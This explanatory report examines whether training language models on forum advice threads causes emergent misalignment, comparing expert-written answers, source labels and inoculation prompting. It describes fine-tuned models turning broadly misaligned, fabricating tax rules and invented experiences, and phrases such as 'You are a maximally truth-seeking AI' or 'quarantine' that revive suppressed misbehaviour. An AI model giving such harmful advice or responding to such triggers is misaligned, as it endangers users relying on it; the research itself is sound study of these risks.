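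Another language model rated how well each answer matched human values, so the 45% rate doesn't mean that the tested model was malicious in nearly half of its answers. The worst results came from safety questions, such as how to put out burning oil. Dangerous advice about a kitchen fire counts as emergent misalignment because it is outside the field of careers, but it is closer to the training data than a wish to rule the world.

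One of the most influential examples told someone with a gap in their career to claim they had been working undercover for an intelligence agency. Another told a landscaper to learn interior design entirely from home renovation shows. Two of the least influential examples are much more like the poor advice a well-meaning stranger might give. One recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, and the other told a nurse that nursing skills wouldn't be much use in customer service.

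Paulo and colleagues found that influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but only moderately. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment, because OpenAI compared whole datasets, whereas Paulo and colleagues ranked examples within one dataset, and most of the examples they print are obviously wrong.

They also mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. A general safety classifier, WildGuard, separated the two almost perfectly, and a model trained on the fifth that it rated safest was not misaligned. A model trained on a random fifth, about half of it bad, was still misaligned. GPT-4o showed no misalignment when half of its finance or law training data was wrong, so a proportion of bad advice that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. The most influential examples also differed between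 models, so a list of examples to delete for one model would work less well for another.

WildGuard's success is of limited use for forums. A classifier trained to recognise unsafe content can easily spot advice to lie about being a spy, but it is unlikely to flag a reply that gives a New York tenant the Texas deadline for returning a deposit.

### Do these results apply to forums?

Errors in forum data might cause misalignment. They are often subtle, and subtle errors were at least as harmful as obvious ones in OpenAI's full datasets. They could also be common enough. In the skin-forum study, 31% of top comments matched none of the dermatologists' diagnoses, which is above the 25% error rate at which OpenAI's health mixture caused misalignment. Not all of those comments were necessarily wrong, and suggesting an unlikely diagnosis for a rash is usually less harmful than telling someone to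 skip the doctor. But nobody has measured the error rate in most advice datasets, so developers can't assume it is low enough to be safe. Voters also favour definitive replies, and overconfidence is one of the few traits linked to an example's influence.

The case against is stronger, partly because GPT-4o wrote the synthetic errors on request, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Many of the health answers tell people not to see a doctor, whereas the most common advice on r/AskDocs is to see one. Forum mistakes come from thousands of people with different gaps in their knowledge, and most appear beside correct replies to similar questions. A model can predict these mistakes without adopting a malicious character, because a well-meaning amateur would write the same thing.

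The apparent motive behind an answer seems to matter, since training prompts that explain away bad examples prevent most of the misalignment on standard tests. Forum replies often show a motive, as when people write that the same thing happened to them or that they hope the asker feels better. A dataset that leaves out such remarks and keeps only the wrong instruction might look more like OpenAI's.

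Training on ordinary advice threads seems unlikely to make a model broadly malicious, particularly when the threads are a small part of the data. It is much more likely to make the model give more wrong advice in the field the threads cover. The argument from sincerity assumes that models learn something different from honest mistakes than from deliberate ones, and an experiment could test that directly.

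### An experiment to settle the question

The experiment suggested in the previous section would train separate models on forum replies that experts judged right, forum replies they judged wrong, and neutral text. This question needs a fourth model, trained on deliberately wrong answers that a language model wrote in the style of the forum. All the answers should respond to similar questions, and the experts should grade the forum replies without seeing the votes.

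If wrong content alone causes emergent misalignment, training on sincere mistakes should cause as much of it as training on deliberate errors. The deliberate errors should cause more if the appearance of bad intent matters. The researchers would also need to match the two sets of errors for seriousness, because a fatal overdose and a wrong vitamin dose are not comparable. Further runs could vary the share of wrong replies. The tests should include questions written like forum posts, to catch any misalignment that short questions miss.

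The amount of expert grading needed may be manageable. About 300 wrong answers were enough to affect OLMo 3 7B, and if a fifth of a forum's replies were wrong, experts could find that many by grading about 1,500.

The closest test is in an appendix to the OpenAI study, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data written by people. The data included about 5,000 low-quality answers to maths questions and 6,000 pieces of vulnerable code from real projects, which they compared with good answers and secure code. Both good and bad data made the model somewhat incoherent, and misaligned answers appeared alongside this. Even a model trained on harmless Python code suggested urinating on a lawn "to assert dominance" over a neighbour.

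Among models that were still reasonably coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset the researchers had used. Models trained on bad data gave slightly more misaligned answers on average than those trained on good data, but not consistently, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. By contrast, training on maths answers that GPT-4o had deliberately got wrong caused broad misalignment. This is the best available evidence that honest mistakes are less dangerous than deliberate ones.

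This evidence does not settle the question because none of the human datasets consisted of wrong medical, legal or financial advice. The bad set of general questions and answers contained items with missing context or prohibited content, which is a different problem from incorrect advice. The models also became incoherent within 5 to 10 training steps, so the versions that were still coherent may have had too little training to learn anything else from the errors. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human answers before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell. The same rewording could allow a longer test of real forum mistakes.

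## Forum questions with newly written answers

A developer who doesn't trust a forum's replies can keep only the questions. Experts or language models then write new answers, which can follow current rules and cite sources. Developers have tried this in law, finance and medicine. The questions still come from people with real problems, but they contain only the facts the askers thought to mention.

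### Legal questions and 850 expert-chosen pages

In *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024) describe LegalQA, which they built from questions posted on r/legaladvice between January 2021 and October 2022. Law professors and law students wrote the answers, typically in under 100 tokens, and linked each one to a web page with more information. The public test set has 323 questions. Employment and family law each make up over a quarter of the collection.

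The experts worked in Canada and answered under Canadian law, although most of the forum's users are American. In one example, someone who doesn't give a location wants to get a family dog back from their father after a divorce. The answer says that dogs are personal property in Ontario and links to a law firm's article. If the asker lived in Ohio, the expert would have introduced a jurisdiction mismatch. This matters less for a test, since each prompt included three worked examples that could show which country's law to use. As training data, the same answers could teach a model to apply Ontario's rules to anyone who leaves out their location.

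Li and colleagues scored each model by having GPT-4 compare its answers with the expert's and mark an answer wrong if the two contradicted each other on the facts. A vague answer such as "talk to a lawyer" could pass because it contains little that could contradict the expert's answer.

The team tested GPT-3.5 with no outside information, with a web page found through Google, and with one of 850 pages that the experts had cited for other questions. A program picked whichever of the 850 pages was closest in meaning to the question. GPT-3.5 did about as well with the experts' pages as with those from Google, or better. The experts' pages had an advantage because they had been chosen for questions from the same forum. GPT-3.5 still did better with web search on employment and corporate law, which make up 37% of the questions.

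One comparison suggests why a small collection can help. A 16-year-old's car door hit another car, and the teenager left. With a page found by Google about the minimum damage that drivers must report, GPT-3.5 answered that the accident might not need reporting. With a page chosen by an expert, it correctly warned about a hit-and-run. However, the printed extract from the expert's page is about who pays for damage, so GPT-3.5 may have been able to give this warning without any page, and the expert's page may have helped only by replacing a misleading one.

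GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval beat every system with retrieval. These models are now old, and the GPT-4 judge may have favoured GPT-4 answers. A small collection is practical because experts can read its 850 pages and replace the outdated ones.

Readers don't necessarily prefer expert answers. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) based the 18 questions in *Objection Overruled!* on posts from r/LegalAdviceUK and collected answers from three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o. One asker's father had received a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and described the law as a ban on obstructing the road. The lawyer who answered worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained the likely penalty.

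Participants who didn't know who had written the advice were still more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers than on the lawyers', with average ratings of 7.23 and 6.74 out of 9. A repeat with 78 new participants found a smaller difference in the same direction. A developer who let lay readers choose between expert and model answers could therefore discard the better legal advice.

### Kuvera's model-written financial advice

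Akhil Theerthala of Perfios Software Solutions used models to write the training answers for Kuvera, the personal-finance model in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (September 2025). The questions came from Reddit posts from before June 2023, particularly in r/personalfinance. Filtering left 405,000 distinct questions, from which Theerthala sampled about 19,000. More than a quarter of them concern debt and credit, and only 196 concern wills and estates.

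A series of prompts produced each answer:

1. A model identified the asker's main problem, the people involved and the important financial facts.
2. A search program retrieved passages on finance and investor psychology, and a model condensed them.
3. A model inferred the asker's emotions and intentions from the wording of the post.
4. A model combined these results into instructions, then wrote the answer.

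At each stage, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini ranked several versions and selected the best to carry forward. Theerthala describes no review by a financial professional. The training data therefore contains model-written reasoning and advice selected by other models.

Theerthala fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on this data and compared it with seven other models of up to 32 billion parameters. On 500 questions, the fine-tuned model's answers were about as close in meaning to the reference answers as those of much larger models. But the same process produced both the reference answers and the training data, so this test rewards answers that resemble the training data.

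In a second test, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 ranked answers to 504 later questions with the model names hidden. Kuvera came fourth of eight for relevance but only around the middle for accuracy, behind models with 12, 24, 27 and 32 billion parameters. The claim that it is comparable with much larger models is therefore better supported for relevance and readable reasoning than for accuracy. The test left out Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much the 19,000 examples improved the model.

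Kuvera's most common serious fault was inventing details about taxes and local rules, including grant programmes that don't exist. In one case, a person in their early fifties asked whether to move an entire retirement account into a Roth account at once, which would push them into a higher tax bracket. Kuvera recommended doing so and gave the wrong transaction type for reporting the move on their tax form. The 32-billion-parameter model explained how to spread the move over several years.

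The SocialFinanceQA models learned to write short replies like Reddit users, whereas Kuvera learned to write organised, sympathetic advice. Kuvera's errors with tax rules show that replacing forum replies with new answers can fix the style without making the facts reliable.

### Medical answers and physicians' scoring criteria

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) pairs forum questions with hospital notes to give clinicians the kind of medical record that forum doctors lack. The questions in its dataset, ArchEHR-QA, are based on HealthCareMagic posts, which came from the collection released with ChatDoctor, according to the published version of the paper. For each post, the researchers found notes about a different patient with a similar problem, then changed details in the post to match the notes, such as "mother" to "father". Licensed clinicians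 wrote answers of about 75 words and cited numbered sentences in the notes.

The first version of ArchEHR-QA had 134 cases, and *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports 167 in the next edition. In one case, a relative asks why surgeons operated on a man's aortic aneurysm. The clinician explains that the aorta had ruptured, which was in the notes but not in the question. That answer is correct for the matched record but could be wrong for the man in the original post, so ArchEHR-QA is better suited to testing whether a model can use a record than to advising the people who posted the questions.

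Physicians can also write scoring criteria instead of answers. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, though not forum threads, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A model's score is

(sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available).

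A set of criteria like this is called a rubric. An invented one for the deposit thread shows how it can reverse the votes:

| Criterion | Points | Ash | Bea | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which state the tenant lives in | +8 | | Yes | |
| Advises giving the landlord a new address in writing | +5 | | | Yes |
| Suggests a demand letter | +3 | Yes | | |
| States one deadline without knowing the state | −8 | Yes | | |
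| **Score out of 16** | | **−5 (−31%)** | **8 (50%)** | **5 (31%)** |

With a rubric, Bea's question scores highest, although a reward model trained on votes might penalise it. A rubric can also credit several different good answers, whereas SFT trains a model to reproduce one.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above search results, by submitting 3,611 HealthBench questions in September 2026. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where physicians had anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

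GPT-4.1 did the grading. In a sample of 3,000 decisions, its agreement with physicians was 0.707, where 1 is perfect, slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another (0.681). Automatic grading therefore seems about as consistent as a second physician for this task, though it can repeat any mistake in the criteria thousands of times.

Developers can use the criteria for training as well as testing. A guide from OpenAI (May 2025) uses a criterion that rewards a model for seeking the most useful missing information. GPT-4.1 had failed this criterion in 44 of 53 cases. One user wanted a definite cause for a clicking knee, with "no if or maybe", and GPT-4.1 named worn cartilage without asking about pain or injuries. The guide demonstrates the training on only 12 synthetic questions about minor matters such as sleep and exercise, so it can't show that the method works on real medical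 posts.

### What an answer costs

Forum replies cost a developer almost nothing beyond collection and filtering. Prices for expert answers vary widely with the country, the difficulty of the question and the work included. For Thai financial law, *NitiBench* (2025) gives rates of about $0.89 for writing a question with its answer and $0.30 for checking and correcting a model's answer. *KoBLEX* (2025) reports that Korean legal experts received about $75 for revising or evaluating 80 model-written items, or about $0.94 per item. The Chinese legal-practice questions in *PLawBench* (2026) each took experts an average of three hours and cost over 100 yuan (about $14).

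American lawyers cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values their time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, and its 3,069 judgments of existing legal work at $48,500 in total, or about $16 each. That does not include writing any answers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that using a model to label opinions in reviews costs between $0.0025 and $0.36 per item, depending on the model. The estimate allows 10,000 tokens per item, which would also be enough for a short model-written answer and some background material.

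| Source of answers | Cost per answer | Coverage in the datasets described | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | Almost nothing | Up to hundreds of thousands of replies | 31% of top comments in the skin-forum study matched none of the dermatologists' diagnoses |
| Experts | $0.89 to over $14 | 134 to about 1,200 questions | No error rate for LegalQA or ArchEHR-QA |
| Models | Under 1 cent to $0.36 | About 19,000 questions in Kuvera | No error rate for Kuvera's training answers |
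| Models, checked by experts | $0.30 to $0.94 for the check | Limited by the experts' time | Depends on which errors the experts notice |

New expert answers to Kuvera's 19,000 questions would cost about $17,000 at the Thai rate, or $7.1 million if American lawyers spent three hours on each answer at $125 an hour. Such costs explain why expert datasets are small, which leaves gaps in what they cover. Even if LegalQA's answers followed state law, its entire test set would average about six questions per US state.

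Checking model drafts offers a compromise. Suppose that a draft costs *d*, a check costs *v*, a new expert answer costs *w*, and experts reject a share *e* of the drafts and write replacements. Checking is cheaper when

*d* + *v* + *e* × *w* < *w*.

At the Thai rates, if drafts cost almost nothing, experts can reject up to 66% of them before it would be cheaper for the experts to write every answer themselves. If each draft costs $0.36, the limit falls to 26%. The formula leaves out errors that a hurried expert misses because the draft looks plausible.

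The missing error rates are a bigger obstacle to choosing a source of answers than the prices are. In a comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, health practitioners rated GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as more accurate than r/AskDocs physicians, so a strong model's answers may already be better than the replies they replace. No comparable test covers state deposit law or retirement accounts. Researchers could have specialists grade forum, expert and model answers to the same few hundred questions, with all the answers put in the same style to hide their source.

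### Experts disagree, and they can't ask

Expert grades would not be perfect either. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians barely changed this figure.

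Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement than medical uncertainty:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Ambiguity or missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement by (0.280/0.720) / (0.132/0.868) ≈ 2.55, but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained. In finance and law, *PRBench* (2025) reports that second experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria others had written. Experts may find it easier to agree on what an answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it.

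Forum questions often lack information because laypeople don't know which facts matter. In an experiment reported in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 undergraduates read about a Chinese civil case and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the other students included 68.1% in descriptions that were nearly as long. When the researchers gave three models incomplete descriptions, the models told the user that something essential was missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time.

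Letting models ask questions helped, but across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, predictions of the court's decision were still about 24% worse on average than when the models had the full facts from the start. An expert who writes an answer to an old thread can't ask the poster anything. The lawyer who explained the traffic ticket noticed that the father "rode" over a speed bump but seemed to have been in a car, and had to give a conditional answer that began with "if".

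Some questions also rest on a false assumption. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects over 1,100 r/AskDocs questions that clinicians redirected instead of answering as asked. If a developer discards those replies and a model answers as if the assumption were true, as ChatGPT did with the "Road Traffic Offenses law", the new answer may be worse than the clinician's.

Experts could write conditional answers, such as one that gives the deposit deadline for each state, or write the follow-up question they would have asked. Both work as training examples. Training on follow-up questions would teach a model to ask them, but someone would have to invent the asker's reply to continue the conversation.

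### Forum errors that survive and experience that doesn't

Even with a thread's original replies deleted, the model that writes the new answers may repeat their mistakes, because its pretraining text may have included the same thread or hundreds of others with the same misconception. Kuvera's process also retrieved text from Bogleheads, an online community of investors, so advice from one group of hobbyists may have replaced advice from another. The models that ranked Kuvera's answers could make the same errors and rank wrong answers highly.

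No published study appears to measure how often this happens. Researchers could test for it by giving a model questions where experts judged the top reply wrong, without showing it the thread. If the model made the forum's specific mistake more often than other plausible ones, that would suggest a common source. A similar test on threads written after the model's training would help separate memorised replies from widespread misconceptions.

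Rewriting a reply carries a more obvious risk of repeating its errors. *MedScore* (2025) used Llama 3.1 to expand 300 answers by physicians on r/AskDocs in plainer language, without adding diagnoses or treatments. This makes a terse answer easier to follow, but it would not correct a wrong diagnosis.

New answers also lose the experience of people who have had the same problem. A law professor can explain a tenant's rights, but someone who has sued a landlord can describe what the judge asked for and how long the money took to arrive. Expert answers are often too short for such detail, averaging 94 words in *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark. A model can write at any length but has no experience to report, and the forum-trained Llama in the AdvisorQA experiment made up experiences of its own.

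Developers can draw on a reply without copying it. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, uses a model to draft scoring criteria from the original doctor's reply. Physicians then revise the criteria and remove any that are too specific to that reply. A lawyer working this way on the deposit thread could reject Ash's deadline but keep Cal's advice to send the landlord a new address in writing.

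## Telling the model where its training data came from

New answers are expensive to write and leave out what forum users learned from having the same problem. A developer can instead keep the original replies and add a source label to each one, which is text identifying where it came from. In experiments so far, labels have been better at controlling when a model uses questionable material than at preventing it from learning the errors.

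### How a source label works

A model trained on unlabelled text learns the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x*. That probability is an average over the sources *s* in the data:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*s* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *s*).

If each training example starts with a label naming its source, the model can learn a separate distribution of answers for each source, p(*y* | *x*, *s*), where *x* is the question, *y* is the answer and *s* is the source. When someone asks a question, the developer adds the label of the source whose answers it wants.

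Suppose people ask what to put on a burned hand. In the training data, 75% of the answers come from a forum and 25% from a medical reference site. All the percentages here are invented.

| Answer | Labelled, forum requested | Labelled, medical reference requested | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool running water | 48% | 96% | 60% |
| Ice | 32% | 4% | 25% |
| Butter | 20% | 0% | 15% |

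Only the first answer is right. Without source labels, a model that samples its answers gives the right one 60% of the time. With labels, this rises to 96% if the developer requests the medical reference. The model can still learn from the forum threads how people describe burns.

The method depends on the better source covering the question. If only forum users have discussed a problem, the model has no reference answers to learn from, and the label may change the tone of its answer without changing the content.

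Developers have used such labels for years. *CTRL* (2019) describes a model that learned "control codes" for different kinds of text. According to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in language models, the code "Opinion" corresponded to posts from r/changemyview, a debate forum. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes pretraining a model on documents prefixed with their content type, language, domain and source.

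### Labels in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a label helps a model prioritize useful text. They trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many facts, such as birthdays and employers, each model stored. Useful biographies made up an eighth of the text, and each fact in them appeared 100 times. The rest described 100 million other people, far too many for the models to learn.

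This junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. The models had no other information about which text was worth learning.

The junk wasn't false and didn't contradict the useful biographies. The result therefore suggests that labels could stop the one-off personal details in forum posts from crowding out statutes and textbooks, but it doesn't show that a label protects a model from a popular wrong answer. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm in this experiment, but a model easily learns a myth that forum users repeat thousands of times.

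Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained language models on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

| Training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | Average score on ten benchmarks |
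|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no labels | 55.7% |
| 240 billion tokens, no labels | 56.7% |
| 160 billion tokens, labels for the first 90% | 56.7% |
| 160 billion tokens, labels throughout | 50.3% |

Adding labels raised the score as much as training on 80 billion extra tokens, although the gain was only one point and the team trained each model once. The last row gives the score when the model received no label at test time. A developer who labels all the training data may therefore worsen the model's answers to ordinary prompts, which have no label.

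The choice of label also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan label also lowered scores on three other tests, by up to 2.9 points. With Wikipedia's address as the label, the model produced much less toxic text.

Replacing the addresses with random strings worked equally well in training. The model seemed to benefit from labels that showed which documents belonged together, even if the labels were meaningless. Shortening each address to its ending, a broad label such as "org", halved the gain, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training. For advice threads, these results favour the label "r/AskDocs" over "Reddit" or "forum".

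Labelling may also make models worse at answering short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew its hidden structure. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. If the same happens with ordinary language, labelling could harm answers to a one-line question about a deposit more than answers to a detailed forum post.

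### Learning which sources to trust

A model might learn to discount an unreliable forum without anyone rating the forum. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people made-up aliases, then trained the model on questions and answers that used the aliases and on statements of who each alias was.

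Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the second never did. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions or answers. They then asked it about the people behind these aliases. For example, if a statement had introduced an alias for Cleopatra, the model should answer "queen" when asked what that person did.

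The model did slightly better on aliases introduced with the reliable tag, and the difference held up across 20 repetitions. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the difference must have come from the first stage of training. The effect was stronger in larger models, so it may be stronger in current ones.

By the same process, a model that often sees r/legaladvice contradict the statutes in its training data might learn less from the forum's next claim. But the effect weakened when the tags predicted accuracy less consistently, and a real forum gets many things right and others wrong. The model also learned some of the unreliable source's statements. When the researchers asked it directly who an alias stood for, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which they could not explain.

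A label can also hide an error without removing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that present false claims as fact, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Adding a special prefix to each document and mixing in ordinary web text made the models less likely to mention the claims in unrelated conversations, but did little to stop them from treating the claims as true when the subject came up. Similarly, a model trained on a labelled forum myth about deposits might not mention it in general conversation but still repeat it when a tenant asks about a deposit.

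### Inoculation prompting

A developer can describe the fault in the training data instead of naming the data's source. In inoculation prompting, the developer pairs each bad training example with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and not adopt it by default.

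Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to a reckless answer to a financial question. The training loss on that answer is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, so training on it changes the model considerably. If the prompt includes "You give reckless financial advice", the probability might be 60%. The loss is then −ln 0.6, or about 0.5, and training on the answer changes the model less.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away" and extends it to DPO. This could help with preference pairs based on votes, since Reddit voters favour definitive answers. A developer could add to each pair an instruction to sound certain, so that training would be less likely to make the model sound certain by default.

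*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method with GPT-4.1, trained on maths answers that were all written in both Spanish and capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

The team then trained models on insecure code and two other datasets that cause broad emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment, but adding an irrelevant instruction did not, so the wording has to describe the problem.

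However, without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour in their training data, such as writing insecure code. An equivalent medical assistant would no longer suggest robbing a bank but would still give bad medical advice.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* and tried it on real forum text. They trained Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 replies from r/changemyview, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Some training prompts asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response".

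Four of the five instructions reduced harassment more than training normally and asking the model to be respectful afterwards. The replies also became slightly more persuasive. The exception was an instruction to write a response that would "trigger a moderation API", which describes harassment only indirectly.

Instructions generally worked better if they had drawn out the bad behaviour before training. This could be a problem for medical data. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to make untrained models give the kind of bad advice found in the data, possibly because the models refused.

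### What brings the behaviour back

Inoculation has since been used outside small experiments. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Research in 2026 has also shown that the suppressed behaviour can return.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model seemed safe on standard tests, but it gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Models not trained on the insecure code did not react this way. In another experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

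One of their datasets is closer to bad advice: 6,000 trivia questions with confident, obviously wrong answers, and an instruction that asks for such answers. The researchers repeated that instruction after training and asked GPT-4.1 unrelated questions. If another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of its responses were misaligned, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Forum replies come from people, so they are probably more like the answers written by another model.

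*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness when the training instructions contain a special quarantine token. Mentioning the ordinary word "quarantine" in a prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. "Sandbox" and "simulation" raised it less.

Developers can't reliably find these triggers by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to revive the behaviour if it put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity between internal states was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning, though the tests covered only two behaviours in one family of models.

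### Improving inoculation with a few good answers

A small number of checked answers makes inoculation more effective. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* on six datasets, including synthetic financial and medical advice. In each dataset, 95% of the examples combined something worth learning with a fault. In one example, a user had $5,000 in emergency savings. The faulty answer used correct financial terms but recommended leveraged funds, which magnify both gains and losses. The good answer suggested an insured savings account.

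The researchers gave the faulty examples an instruction such as "You give reckless financial advice". They repeated the 5% of examples that were good until these filled a quarter of the training set, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the fault. Some of these prompts were irrelevant, such as a statement about how long honey keeps. Models trained this way showed less of the fault and kept more of the useful behaviour than models trained with ordinary inoculation. They were also less broadly misaligned for all three kinds of harmful advice tested.

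Mistaking faulty answers for good ones when sorting the examples made the fault much more common, while mistakenly giving the instruction to good answers did little harm. A developer working with forum data should therefore give the instruction to any reply they are unsure about, and exempt only those that experts have checked. However, the experiment's sorting mistakes were random, whereas a reviewer of real threads is more likely to miss the same kind of subtle error repeatedly.

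Africa and Holmes tried to prevent users from bringing back the bad behaviour. They taught the model a new token that represented this behaviour, used the token as the training instruction, and removed it before testing. In the main tests where the comparison was informative, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after training with the Dymkiewicz method, compared with at most 8% after training with the new one. Some typed prompts still produced dangerous medical advice.

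Both methods did much worse on real replies from r/changemyview. These are the average harassment scores, out of 100, when the prompt did not ask for harassment:

| Model trained on r/changemyview | No inoculation | Dymkiewicz method | Removable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.8 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 8.8 | 20.3 | 19.7 |

The scores fell modestly for two models and more than doubled for the third. Wichers and colleagues had better results with the same forum, but they used a different model and compared inoculation with a different alternative. A method that works on synthetic advice may therefore not work on real threads.

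### Labelling real advice threads

A label for a whole forum can't separate its good answers from its bad ones. In the example of the burned hand, suppose verified doctors wrote a fifth of the forum's answers and were right 80% of the time, while everyone else was right 40% of the time. The average is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%,

which is the forum's figure in the table. A model with only a forum label learns this average. If the doctors' replies have their own label, the developer can request answers that are right 80% of the time.

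Labels for the state and year could separate answers based on different laws, though each extra label leaves fewer examples in each group. If answers were also labeled by votes, asking for a high-scoring answer would also mean asking for the confidence and jokes that voters reward.

The model may also produce forum-like answers when nobody requests them. Without a label, it has to infer the likely source from the question, and people often write to chatbots much as they write to Reddit. If a long personal story raises the inferred chance of a forum source from 75% to 95%, the probability of the right answer about the burn falls from 60% to

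0.95 × 48% + 0.05 × 96% ≈ 50%.

Adding the medical label to every conversation might prevent this, but the label and the style of the question would then point to different sources. Only a test could show which has more influence.

Most existing models have also read many unlabelled threads during pretraining. T5, for example, already used some of the forum's phrasing before it was trained on MedRedQA. Labelling threads during fine-tuning doesn't attach labels to what the model learned earlier. The experiment with aliases tested only statements that the model read after it had learned what the tags indicated.

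A developer can label a new model's training data from the start, since many web collections store each page's address. Gao and colleagues' design would still need an unlabelled final phase. It would make sense to keep unchecked forum replies out of that phase, because it teaches the model how to answer without a label.

The main experiments on learned trust and inoculation used invented facts, synthetic advice, code, or arguments from r/changemyview, not real medical, legal, or financial threads. Gao and colleagues labelled text by website, so their results can't show whether a label for r/AskDocs or r/legaladvice would improve advice.

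Inoculation is especially poorly suited to ordinary forum mistakes. Wichers and colleagues point out that the developer has to know what the unwanted behaviour is before training. The instruction "You give reckless financial advice" describes a reply that recommends gambling with emergency savings, but not a careful, polite reply with the wrong legal deadline. A developer who knew enough to write an accurate instruction for the second reply could correct the deadline instead.

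## What the law makes developers disclose about training data

A developer can label the source of every training example without telling anyone outside the company what those sources are. Several laws now require some disclosure, but none deals specifically with forum advice. Legislators and regulators wrote them mainly for copyright holders, people comparing AI products, and doctors using clinical software.

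A hypothetical company can show how much these laws reveal. It fine-tunes an existing model on 50,000 Reddit answers and offers the model to the public as a health, legal or financial assistant. Its users might want to know whether the company used Reddit, which communities the answers came from, how the company chose them, and who checked them.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, to publish a summary of their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline". According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then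 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the duty began in August 2026.

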